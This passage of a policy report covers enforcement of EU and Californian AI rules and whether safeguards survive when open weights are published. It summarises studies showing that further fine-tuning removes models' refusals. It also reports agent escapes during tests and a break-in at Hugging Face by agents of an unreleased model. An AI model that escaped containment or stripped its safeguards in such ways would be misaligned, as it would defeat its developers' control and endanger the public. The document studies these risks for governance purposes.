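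This last point limits what any demand for information can achieve, because a developer may answer honestly and still leave out most of the incidents. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agent tests in a month, reviews the logs of a random 200 and finds one escape. It can truthfully report one known incident. If the sample is typical, there were about 50 escapes in total, although an estimate based on a single case could easily be far too high or too low.

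When asked what might happen next, Virkkunen said the Commission always starts by requesting information and could also open investigations. She didn't announce a fine or an order against either company.

### Missing summaries of training data

It is much easier to check whether a company has published a summary of its training data, because every provider of a general-purpose model must publish one using the Commission's template. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports on a Mozilla-supported study that checked for these summaries. The researchers built a method for grading them, based on quality-management practices from software development.

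Blankvoort and colleagues found only a few summaries to grade. Four of the five they reviewed passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, a Swiss model that received top marks in every category. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none by March 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can write a good summary, large companies can too. Large companies do seem able to do the work, but they may also fear that a detailed summary would help copyright holders sue them.

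The 80% pass rate is a poor measure of compliance in general, because the study could grade only companies that had published a summary. The note on Mondaq indicates that none of the roughly 20 companies that received the copyright questions in August had one. If so, adding them to the five in the study lowers the pass rate to four out of 25, or 16%. This rough figure still leaves out companies that had no summary but were already in talks with the Commission.

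A missing summary doesn't always prove a breach, either. A company might argue that its 2026 product is an update of a model released before August 2025, so its summary isn't due until August 2027. To test that argument, the AI Office would need to know whether the company had started a new pre-training run, which it can find out through a request for information.

The grades also can't show whether a summary is true. A company could describe its sources in detail but leave out a collection of pirated books, and a reader wouldn't see the omission. The office could demand the company's internal list of data sets under Article 91 and compare it with the summary.

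The possible fine is large enough to matter. A company with €2 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €60 million, which is surely far more than the cost of writing a summary. A start-up with €10 million in annual turnover could be fined up to €15 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a start-up that was merely late would presumably pay much less.

### An accusation under SB 53

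In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The dispute was about OpenAI's own safety framework, which the law requires it to publish and follow. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

SB 53 lists topics that a framework must cover but lets the developer decide most of what to promise. Suppose a company promises "enhanced monitoring" for any model that could "substantially assist" a cyberattack. It then releases a model that finds serious flaws in a third of the programs it examines, and monitors it no more closely than its other models. A critic would call this a clear breach, but the company could answer that the assistance isn't substantial because an expert still has to turn each flaw into a working attack.

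It isn't obvious how a court should decide such a case. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the critic. But a framework isn't a contract with the public, and courts tend to be reluctant to penalise a company for breaking a rule it could reasonably have read another way. If a court took the second approach, a company that wrote a vague framework would be protected by its vagueness.

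Developers would then have a reason to promise less. A company that commits to two outside tests at least 30 days before every release can be caught if it does only one. It would be much safer committing to "appropriate testing", which tells the public almost nothing. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company could respond to an accusation by making the text clearer or weaker.

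The Midas Project could not sue for a penalty, because only the state Attorney General can seek one. Its claim still shows that outsiders can check some of a company's conduct by comparing the company's framework with what it publishes about each model. New York may be able to reduce the vagueness, because its new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. If the office defined a term such as "substantially assist", every large developer would have to use the same meaning. The definition could go out of date quickly, but the office could revise it without waiting for the legislature.

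### A break-in by an unreleased model

The Hugging Face break-in was much more serious, but SB 53 probably didn't apply to most of it. More than 700 agents joined the attack, according to ECO, and the incident involved a model OpenAI had not yet released.

SB 53's transparency report is due when a developer releases a frontier model, so a model still in testing doesn't need one. The break-in probably wasn't a reportable incident either, because nobody was hurt. It would be reportable if a model had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but that would be hard to prove without the agents' full logs.

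The law still affects unreleased models, because a large developer's framework has to cover internal use. If a company promised in its framework that no agent in a hacking test could reach the internet, and one did, the company might have broken the law by breaking that promise. If it had promised only "suitable containment", the same argument would arise as over GPT-5.3-Codex.

European rules let officials do more. The break-in was reported to the AI Office, which could then ask about similar cases. But the Commission asked its questions more than three months after the attack. Hundreds of agents can act within hours in such an incident, so any regulator that relies on written questions will be dealing with the aftermath.

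### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, reportedly for unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither kind of claim depends on how much compute a company used to train a model or whether it has released the model.

California's unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To show that a practice was unlawful, the state can rely on a breach of another statute, which could in principle include SB 53. The state can also argue that a practice was unfair or deceptive without showing that it broke an AI law. The maximum penalty is usually $2,500 per violation, but a court may count violations by the number of people affected. With 100,000 affected customers, the maximum could reach $250 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

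A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. Suing for public nuisance appeals to governments mainly because a court can order a company to stop the harm or pay to clean it up. Californian cities and counties sued lead paint manufacturers for public nuisance and won a settlement of about $300 million, but the case took almost 20 years.

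These older laws avoid many of the problems in deciding which models a statute covers, but the state has to prove that OpenAI's conduct was wrongful and, for the nuisance claim, that it helped cause a public harm. SB 53 was meant to be simpler to enforce in this respect, because a company that fails to publish a framework has broken the law even if no harm results. General laws also give developers less guidance in advance than a compute threshold does.

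### Two models suspended

The quickest result came in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Legislators didn't write the law behind the directive for AI models. Export controls restrict which foreign people and companies may receive a technology, and the government can apply them to a product without first proving that its maker did anything wrong.

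Because the directive named the models, officials didn't have to calculate training compute or decide whether a modified version counted as new, and everyone knew which company was responsible. Officials could check much of the result from outside, because customers get no answer from a suspended model. But they would have needed Anthropic's records to find out whether its own staff were still using the models.

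Most importantly, Anthropic could comply because it kept the weights on servers it controlled, so it could cut off access without having to find anyone else's copy. Export controls can be hard to apply to an API because a company may not know where a customer is or who is using the account. But a company that can't reliably tell permitted users from prohibited ones can still comply by cutting off everyone.

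This kind of order can take a product away from customers who depend on it and have done nothing wrong, and developers can't tell beforehand which model the government will name next. Hashim made a similar complaint about the decision to hold back GPT-5.6 later that month. A published test would make such decisions more predictable, and a right to a quick review would help a company whose model the government had misjudged. Neither would help officials enforce an order if the developer had already posted the weights for anyone to download.

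## Whether safeguards survive once weights are public

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model has passed every check so far. It declared its training compute correctly, and its service refused all 3,000 dangerous requests that a tester sent. A month later, the developer publishes the weights. The test results still apply to the service, but anyone who downloads the weights gets only part of the system the tester examined.

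### What the download leaves behind

| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in post-training | Present, and the developer can strengthen them | Present at first, but further training can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Cover every request | Work only if the person running the copy installs them and leaves them on |
| Monitoring | The developer can read its logs | The developer sees nothing |
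| Account bans | Stop a known abuser, at least until he opens another account | There are no accounts to ban |
| Repairs | One update reaches every customer | Each owner decides whether to install the update |
| Knowledge left out of the training data | Still missing | Still missing, unless someone supplies it |

Of a model's safeguards, only its refusals and the gaps in its knowledge are in the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone can switch it off, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). They still recommend including one because it prevents some accidents and gives honest companies something to build on. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights.

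Researchers have repeatedly shown that further training can remove a model's refusals with little data and computing power. Training can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless data had this effect, so a hospital that fine-tunes a copy of a model on its own records could make it less safe without knowing it.

One skilled team can remove a model's refusals and publish the result, so most people who want such a model can download it instead of making their own. The largest models are somewhat less accessible, because running them takes expensive hardware and some expertise.

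A customer of a fine-tuning service can sometimes weaken a hosted model's refusals too, but the developer can then close the account and correct the model.

A developer can therefore meet a duty on the day it releases a model's weights but be unable to meet it a week later. If it has promised in its safety framework to ban users who repeatedly ask for help with weapons, it can keep that promise only for customers of its API.

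### Training a model to resist changes

Some researchers have tried to build into a model's weights safeguards that would survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) presents a method called TAR. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attempt to remove the safeguard, then adjusts the weights to make such attempts fail.

They applied it to Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about expert biology that is related to weapons but not directly hazardous, where guessing gives a score of 25%. They then tried up to 26 variations of further training to restore the knowledge.

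| Version of the model | Biosecurity score before tampering | Average score after tampering | General knowledge before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Best earlier method tested | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

The earlier method hid the knowledge from ordinary users but lost most of its effect after tampering, whereas TAR kept the average score fairly close to guessing. However, across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

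TAR did much worse when other researchers tested it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of the original tests five times each to allow for chance variation between runs. The original scores had been close to guessing in two tests and about 45% in the third. In the repeats, the highest score in each test was above 60%, near that of the model without a safeguard.

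A single run or an average can therefore make a safeguard look much stronger than it is, because someone trying to defeat it needs to succeed only once. If one attempt in five succeeds, someone who makes five attempts has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^5).

Qi and colleagues found that a model trained with an early version of TAR scored about 25% in the standard question format, but more than 45% when they changed the format and read its full answers. A model trained with a later version largely regained the knowledge after further training on material that didn't contain it. The method seems to have hidden the knowledge without removing it. They found similar weaknesses in a second method, and argued that even testing such safeguards is very difficult.

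More recent evidence supports this. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters kept refusing harmful requests after tampering. Five had extra defences, including TAR. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 settings for each kind, and scored the answers from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing one). They counted an attempt only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that answers everything badly is of little use for causing harm.

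Every model failed at least one kind of tampering, with a worst score above 0.74. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers often reported their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, but that the best defences withstood several hundred in outside tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure.

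### Leaving the knowledge out

*TamperBench* tested refusals, which depend on a model withholding something it can do. A developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough early test of this approach. The researchers came from Oxford University, Britain's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models.

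The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the data. For the others, a program searched every document for terms from a list related to dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents used in pre-training. In another version, they used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents late in training and put some of them back. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

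The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than the unfiltered one and did about as well on unrelated tests. The researchers then trained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to learning this material, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training.

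This is a strong result compared with earlier methods, but the attack was small, using about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. It took around 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $60 at the $1.80 per chip-hour assumed earlier, or somewhat more for the newer chips used here. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can train for 100 steps can probably train for thousands more.

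They think the harder part may be finding good material to train on. The data and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably take rarer expertise. But nobody knows how much of that material an attacker would need.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text, made it harder for the models to use the passages, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages together. The researchers note that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. That is true of a simple fact, but a model could also explain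 a passage that the person can't understand.

Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It has worked less well against toxic language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can learn from almost any kind of text. Hacking skills would probably be hard to filter out too, since they come largely from ordinary programming. The experiment used small, text-only models and multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether a much larger model would work out the missing facts from the other biology it had learned.

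Work since then has been mixed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a more precise method that filters individual tokens, because removing whole documents can throw away a lot of useful text. According to the summary in *DETER* (2026), token-level filtering becomes more effective as models grow, and it tolerates some mistakes in labelling the data. *DETER* proposes suppressing a subject while the model is learning, so that teaching the model that subject later takes more training. It measures durability by how much extra training a model needs to match one that never had the safeguard, which is also a useful measure for regulators.

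The clearest evidence against filtering comes from models that work with proteins instead of ordinary language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that further training could reverse the filtering at relatively low cost. The sequences came from public sources, so an attacker might easily find the missing data. This suggests that filtering will protect a subject poorly if the relevant data is easy to collect, though it doesn't refute the results for language models.

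### What a regulator could require before release

An order to withdraw a model does little once other people have copies, so a regulator has to act before the developer publishes the weights. SB 53's transparency report is due at release, which may be too late. The notification required by the EU can reach the Commission before training begins, and the Commission could then ask whether the provider plans to publish the weights. The table gives rough costs of three possible requirements for the hypothetical model.

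| Requirement | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model as an attacker might modify it | About $330,000 of chip time, plus expert staff | Covers only what the testers thought of |
| Filter dangerous subjects out of the training data | About $140,000 of chip time, plus some lost knowledge | Someone can supply or teach the knowledge later |
| Release the model in stages | Weeks or months of delay for legitimate users | Control ends when the weights go out |

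**Testing the model as modified.** The developer or an outside team removes the safeguards, trains the model to be as dangerous as they can make it, and measures what it can do. *TamperBench* uses nine kinds of tampering with 40 settings each. If each setting took one training run of 305 million tokens, the number used in *Deep Ignorance*, the 360 runs would require about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the hypothetical model. At the prices assumed earlier, that compute would cost less than 1% of the $45 million spent on training. Finding people with the skills to run and interpret the tests would probably be harder than paying for the chips.

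*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reported that public disclosures did not suggest that open-weight developers thoroughly tested their models after removing the safeguards. OpenAI did test modified versions of its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. It reported that they didn't reach its "high" capability thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Testing modified versions is more informative than testing whether the original models refuse requests, but OpenAI set the thresholds and ran the tests itself. A regulator could require that outsiders repeat the tests with full access to the weights.

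Tse and colleagues recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models, because the developer can't rely on later safeguards. Suppose a company puts extra filters on a hosted model once it scores 60% on a test of help with weapons. The company might withhold an open release at 45%, and it would have to apply that threshold to the modified version.

They would also compare the model with what people can already get elsewhere, since releasing a model with widely available abilities adds little risk. But if each developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the total increase in risk can become large. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline as well as with its latest rival.

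Filtering the training data in *Deep Ignorance* took 80 chips about a day and a half. The hypothetical model's 15 trillion tokens are about 27 times as much text, so the same process would take roughly 79,000 chip-hours. The loss to biologists could matter more than the computing time, because a filter that removes weapons-related virology will probably also remove some useful vaccine research.

If the regulator asks for filtering only after pre-training is finished, the developer may have to repeat it and spend the $45 million again. A filtering requirement therefore needs a trigger that applies before training starts, such as a compute threshold.

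The regulator would also have to check that the filtering happened. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they measured success. An auditor could ask for the filter's code and logs, run the filter on a sample of the final training data and count how many dangerous documents remained. Testing the finished model alone would not be enough, because a safeguard added later can hide dangerous knowledge that the model still has.

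In a **staged release**, a developer gives a model to selected testers first, then offers it through an API, and publishes the weights only if no serious problems appear. Tse and colleagues say Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in 2026, starting with vetted security partners. Their account relies on the company's own statement, and the company helped write the framework.

The early stages give defenders time to repair software flaws that the model can find, and the developer can still stop the release if it discovers a problem. The developer learns less about what happens when strangers change the weights, unless it asks some testers to try. The delay may also achieve little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models about a year behind closed ones, while the Singapore consensus says several months.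 On either estimate, a staged release can give defenders some time, but not several years.

### How long a test result stays true

None of these measures can prove that a safeguard will last. A test shows that certain people failed to remove it with certain methods and a given amount of effort. Methods of attack improve while the published weights stay the same, and someone with more money, better data or a new idea may later remove the safeguard.

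Qi and colleagues suggest a more modest claim, borrowed from the certification of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. An open-weight model's safeguard could similarly be rated as having withstood 360 attempts, of up to 305 million tokens each, by a team with full access. The rating should be based on the worst result, since an attacker doesn't care about the average.

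A regulator would know from this what it was accepting, but the comparison with safes is imperfect. A burglar has to break into each safe separately and might set off an alarm, while someone who removes a model's safeguard can do it in private and give the result to thousands of people.

One reasonable reading of the evidence is hopeful. The field has only recently started changing what models learn, and this gave a more than tenfold improvement with few drawbacks. Many would-be criminals lack the data, patience or skill to undo such changes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for more investment in built-in safeguards on similar grounds, though it describes them as early-stage and technically demanding.

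The evidence also suggests that strong claims about the durability of safeguards have often weakened when outsiders tested them. Every model in *TamperBench* failed. Filtering training data has done better, but the largest tests in *Deep Ignorance* were far smaller than a well-funded group could afford. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the real-world effectiveness of these safeguards a key evidence gap.

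Safeguards that make misuse harder but not impossible are good enough for models whose worst misuse would be limited, because they will prevent some of it. But if a model could help cause a catastrophe, even one successful attacker may be too many. A regulator should assume that someone will eventually remove such a model's safeguards, and decide whether to allow the weights to be released based on what the model can do without safeguards.

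## Who answers for an open-weight model and its copies

A regulator deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights has to weigh the benefits against irreversible harm. Supporters and critics of open release disagree about that balance and about how much evidence of danger should be enough to stop a release. Once the weights are public, someone also has to be held legally responsible, which is difficult if the developer is on another continent and other people have made thousands of versions of its model.

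### The case for open release

A travel agency that rents a model through an API must accept the developer's prices and loses its chatbot if the developer withdraws the model. With downloaded weights, it can move the chatbot to any company that rents out suitable servers. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patient records stay in the building.

Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Researchers can look inside the model, retrain it and repeat another team's test on the same weights. Much of the research on tamper resistance depended on this access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. The paper also lists a less centralised industry among the benefits,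 although it is mainly about managing the risks.

Supporters often add that regulators should judge a release by its marginal risk, the added danger that Narayanan and Kapoor would measure. The result depends on what the regulator compares the new model with. Suppose a closed model can find serious flaws in banking software, but its developer blocks most such requests and bans customers who keep trying. If an open model with the same skill is released, a criminal who could get little help from the closed service can use the skill freely. A regulator who compares only the models' skills may miss this danger, because the skill already exists. The fair comparison is with what the closed service lets people do, including what they can get by evading its filters.

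A law based on marginal risk would let developers publish models without permission and would restrict a release only if there is evidence that it adds substantial danger. Other rules would deal with harmful uses.

### The case for restricting it

The main argument for restricting open-weight models is that a developer can't undo a release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. As Casper and colleagues point out, it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI also can't see what people do with their copies.

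Barnett makes a stronger version of this argument about models that could cause a catastrophe or be modified to cause one. He considers the release of such a model almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A government trying to contain published weights would therefore have to monitor very small clusters as well as large data centres.

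He thinks keeping the weights private wouldn't fully solve the problem. Training creates many copies of a model on different chips, along with saved earlier versions, and nobody can reliably prove that a developer has deleted them all. He concludes that if governments want to be able to restrain AI later, they should prevent anyone from training such a model. He would let people keep using existing models, which he doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous.

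Both sides could therefore accept the release of a small model that summarises patient notes. They disagree most about a powerful new model whose abilities nobody has fully measured. Under a marginal-risk rule, the developer could publish it unless someone showed that it added danger. Barnett wants governments to act before the evidence is clear, because they may be too late if they wait for it.

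### What the EU waives

EU law doesn't require permission for an open release, and it exempts some open models from paperwork. The European Commission (2025) explains the exemptions in its guidelines.

| Duty | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Any systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Waived | Required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Waived | Required |
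| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Waived | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | Doesn't apply | Required |

The reasoning is that open models help research and economic growth, and that a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use has already disclosed much of what the documents would cover. But nobody can tell from the weights what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright, so the duties on those two points remain.

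The waiver would apply to the mixture-of-experts version of the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model, which took 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, if the developer published it under a suitable licence. The dense version took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and is presumed to pose systemic risk, so the waiver would not cover it. The two files are the same size, and anyone can copy either one.

The Commission holds that an open licence isn't enough to exempt a systemic-risk model. This makes sense given the reason for the waiver, because published weights show how a model is built but not whether its developer tested if it would help with weapons, or how the developer responded to the results.

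The waiver also depends on the licence. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A developer loses the waiver if it allows only research use, charges commercial users, or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate licence. It can still sell optional technical support and forbid specific dangerous uses, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups.

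The waiver leaves the AI Office with less to check for smaller models. Suppose a developer in Singapore publishes a model and says training it took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure is 1.2 × 10^25. If the claim were true, the developer would not need to keep technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. The AI Office could still ask how the developer arrived at the figure, but it might have no local contact and no prepared file to examine.

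### When a developer excludes the EU

A developer can avoid the EU rules by keeping its model out of the EU. Suppose a Canadian company supplies the dense model only outside the EU, but a Spanish company builds it into a chatbot and sells that in Spain. Under the guidelines, the model is now on the EU market. The Canadian company is its provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other companies' products. If it has ruled these out, the Spanish company becomes the provider.

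The Spanish company would take on a systemic-risk provider's duties without changing any weights, which might surprise it, since a company that fine-tunes a model usually stays far below the one-third line. It could test the model because it has the file, but it could not write an honest summary of training data it has never seen. Even for a smaller model, it could not easily claim the open-source waiver, because a licence that forbids use in the EU probably isn't free and open-source under the Act. The sensible choice would be to use a different model.

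The rule protects Europeans from products for which nobody is responsible, but it applies only when there is a product. If a programmer in Lyon downloads the Canadian model and runs it at home, no company is selling anything built on it in the EU.

The developer's position is less clear when it posts the weights on a public website that Europeans can use but excludes them in the licence. The Commission treats uploading a model for direct download in the EU as placing it on the market, and it wrote the rule about exclusion for models first supplied elsewhere. A developer that also blocked European downloads would have a better argument that it had stayed out of the EU market, even if some people got around the block.

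### Developers beyond the regulator's reach

Some of the strongest open-weight models come from China. In September 2026, Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored slightly above two other Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on a widely used index. The scores don't show whether any of the three took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so they don't determine which EU duties apply.

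The EU's rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, but enforcing them is harder. Xiaomi sells phones across Europe, so it has revenue a regulator could reach there and a business it would want to protect. A laboratory that only publishes weights might have no office, customers or bank account in the EU, and a Chinese court might not help the Commission collect a fine.

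Chinese developers may still follow the rules. Some were among the companies the AI Office sent questions to in August, and Z.AI has worked with a safety organisation on a risk framework for open models. A company that hopes to sell services in Europe later also has a reason to cooperate. But if a developer refuses, officials have to turn to someone within easier reach.

| Party | What officials can require | What they can't achieve this way |
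|---|---|---|
| Authorised representative in the EU | Keep the technical documentation, answer the AI Office's requests and cooperate with it | Change the model, or make the developer pay a fine |
| Hosting platform | Act on illegal files that it knows about | Delete copies that people have already downloaded |
| Company that uses the model | Follow the rules for its own product or use, or stop | Stop other companies from using the same weights |

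Under Article 54 of the AI Act, the developer's EU representative must check that the developer has prepared its documentation and met its other duties, and must keep the documents available for ten years. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office. The office would then learn of a possible breach but lose its EU contact for the developer when it needed one.

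**The platform.** If a developer uploads a model to another company's website, the European Commission treats the developer as the provider, rather than the website. The Commission's power to request a recall under the AI Act also applies to providers. A platform such as Hugging Face has separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, and can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. This rule works for a model built to produce illegal images, but it's much less certain that a set of weights counts as illegal content because a company in another country hasn't filed a risk assessment.

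A hospital in Munich that uses a Chinese model to decide which emergency patients to treat first has its own duties, including human oversight and keeping logs. German officials can inspect the hospital without help from China. But the hospital can't tell them how the developer tested the model unless the developer has published that.

A rule that applies only to domestic developers would also give a government limited time before open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and in July Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on hacking tasks. Casper and colleagues' paper estimates six to twelve months, based on sources from 2024 and 2025.

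If a closed model gained a dangerous hacking skill in January, an open model might have it between May and August, according to the newer estimates. An American ban on open releases wouldn't change that if the open model came from China. Four months is enough to repair some of the software flaws the closed model can find, but it's a short time for a regulator. The AI Office took about ten weeks to move from its first formal questions to its second set for OpenAI and Anthropic.

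### How licences get lost

A developer can try to control its published weights through the licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, a 2025 study, found that 12.1% of models on Hugging Face had a "responsible AI" licence, which prohibits listed uses, while 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence. A prohibition does little if downstream users never see it, and several studies suggest that they often don't.

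*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model had 146 descendants over several generations. Across 320,065 links between a parent and a model made from it, the licence changed about 15% of the time. If that rate held at every step, about 52% of models four steps from the original would have kept its licence throughout (0.85^4).

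Derivative models that changed licence mostly moved from a restrictive one to a looser one. The licence for Google's Gemma models prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the terms. Gemma derivatives with a different licence usually had MIT or Apache 2.0, which have neither condition. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers care more about openness than about the small risk of a lawsuit.

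More licence terms disappear when someone builds a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced about 7,000 models into some 136,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, a permissive licence replaced restrictive terms. Licences written for AI, with their limits on use, survived in only 0.4%.

Those figures probably overstate how often people break a licence, because the researchers looked for code that loads a model by name. Such a program may download the weights from the original page when it runs, in which case the programmer hasn't redistributed the model. Programmers can also license their own code permissively if they pass on the model's terms separately. But a user who reads only the application's licence still won't learn that the model has restrictions.

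Even permissive licences usually require people to keep the licence text and copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8% of the permissively labelled models they examined didn't include the licence text. Of the applications that used models with the full text and notice, only 5.75% kept the notice.

Most of this is a private matter between copyright holders and the people who copy their work. It concerns regulators when a public duty depends on the licence. Suppose the Canadian developer's exclusion of the EU is missing from the licence after two rounds of fine-tuning, and the Spanish company downloads a version labelled as MIT-licensed. The company could become responsible for a systemic-risk model with no warning that the original developer had excluded the EU.

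Models this far removed from the original are fairly common. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study of downloads from Hugging Face, found that 7% were of models that had been modified at least twice.

Documentation gets thinner too. A model card is the page on which a developer describes a model, its uses and its limits. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording marked them as automatically generated. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "safety card" that would list a model's ancestors, the steps its developer took to make it safer, and its safety test results. This would help the Spanish company if everyone filled it in honestly. Platforms could require the card before an upload, but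 they'd still need a way to check it.

### Tracing a copy to its parent

Laufer and colleagues' family trees rely on what people declare when they upload a model. A company that wants to hide its model's origin can leave out the parent model's name. An investigator then has to work out the connection from the model itself.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, proposes a test that needs only the models' answers. Fine-tuning usually changes a model little, so a fine-tuned model tends to answer like its parent. Suppose an investigator sends 1,000 varied prompts to a suspect model and finds that the first word of its answer matches the alleged parent's 62% of the time. That alone proves nothing, because unrelated models often choose the same word. So she also compares the suspect with several models that can't be its parent. If the closest of them matches only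 45% of the time, the extra similarity is far too large to be chance.

Her result can be wrong if her list of models is incomplete. If the suspect and the alleged parent both came from a third model that she left out, they might resemble each other without either being the other's parent, and she could reach the wrong conclusion even with very convincing statistics.

Other methods compare the weights directly, which can reveal more but requires access to both files. Casper and colleagues list several problems that existing methods don't handle well:

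- A merged model has two or more parents, while most methods look for one.
- Distillation can pass abilities to a model with a completely different architecture, so there may be no matching weights to find.
- A test may detect a connection without showing how much each parent contributed.
- Someone may deliberately disguise a model's origin.

The number of models is also a problem. If a test wrongly linked one unrelated model in 1,000 to a particular parent, running it on all 1.86 million models would produce about 1,860 false matches. The test would be much more useful for checking a suspicion that began with a complaint or an employee's report. Even then, a match would show where the weights came from but not who changed them or uploaded the file.

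A developer could make copies easier to trace by watermarking the weights before release. But common changes, such as fine-tuning, merging and compression, can make current watermarks undetectable. Casper and colleagues found no mention of watermarks or any other way to trace copies in the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. Some developers may use such methods without saying so.

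### Whether removal still helps

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can set terms that let them remove models modified for harmful purposes. The best evidence on what happens after removal comes from image models. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 23,947 models on eight sites that were openly advertised for uses the major platforms prohibit or restrict. One site, an archive, lists models from elsewhere and publishes no content policy. Of its 8,318 harmful models, 997 (12%) were still available there after their original platform had removed them.

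This shows that removal can fail, but not how often. To find that out, the researchers would need the total number of models the platform had removed. The 997 models saved in the archive would be most of the total if the platform had removed 1,200, but only about 5% if it had removed 20,000. The study also doesn't show how many people gave up when they couldn't find a model in the usual place.

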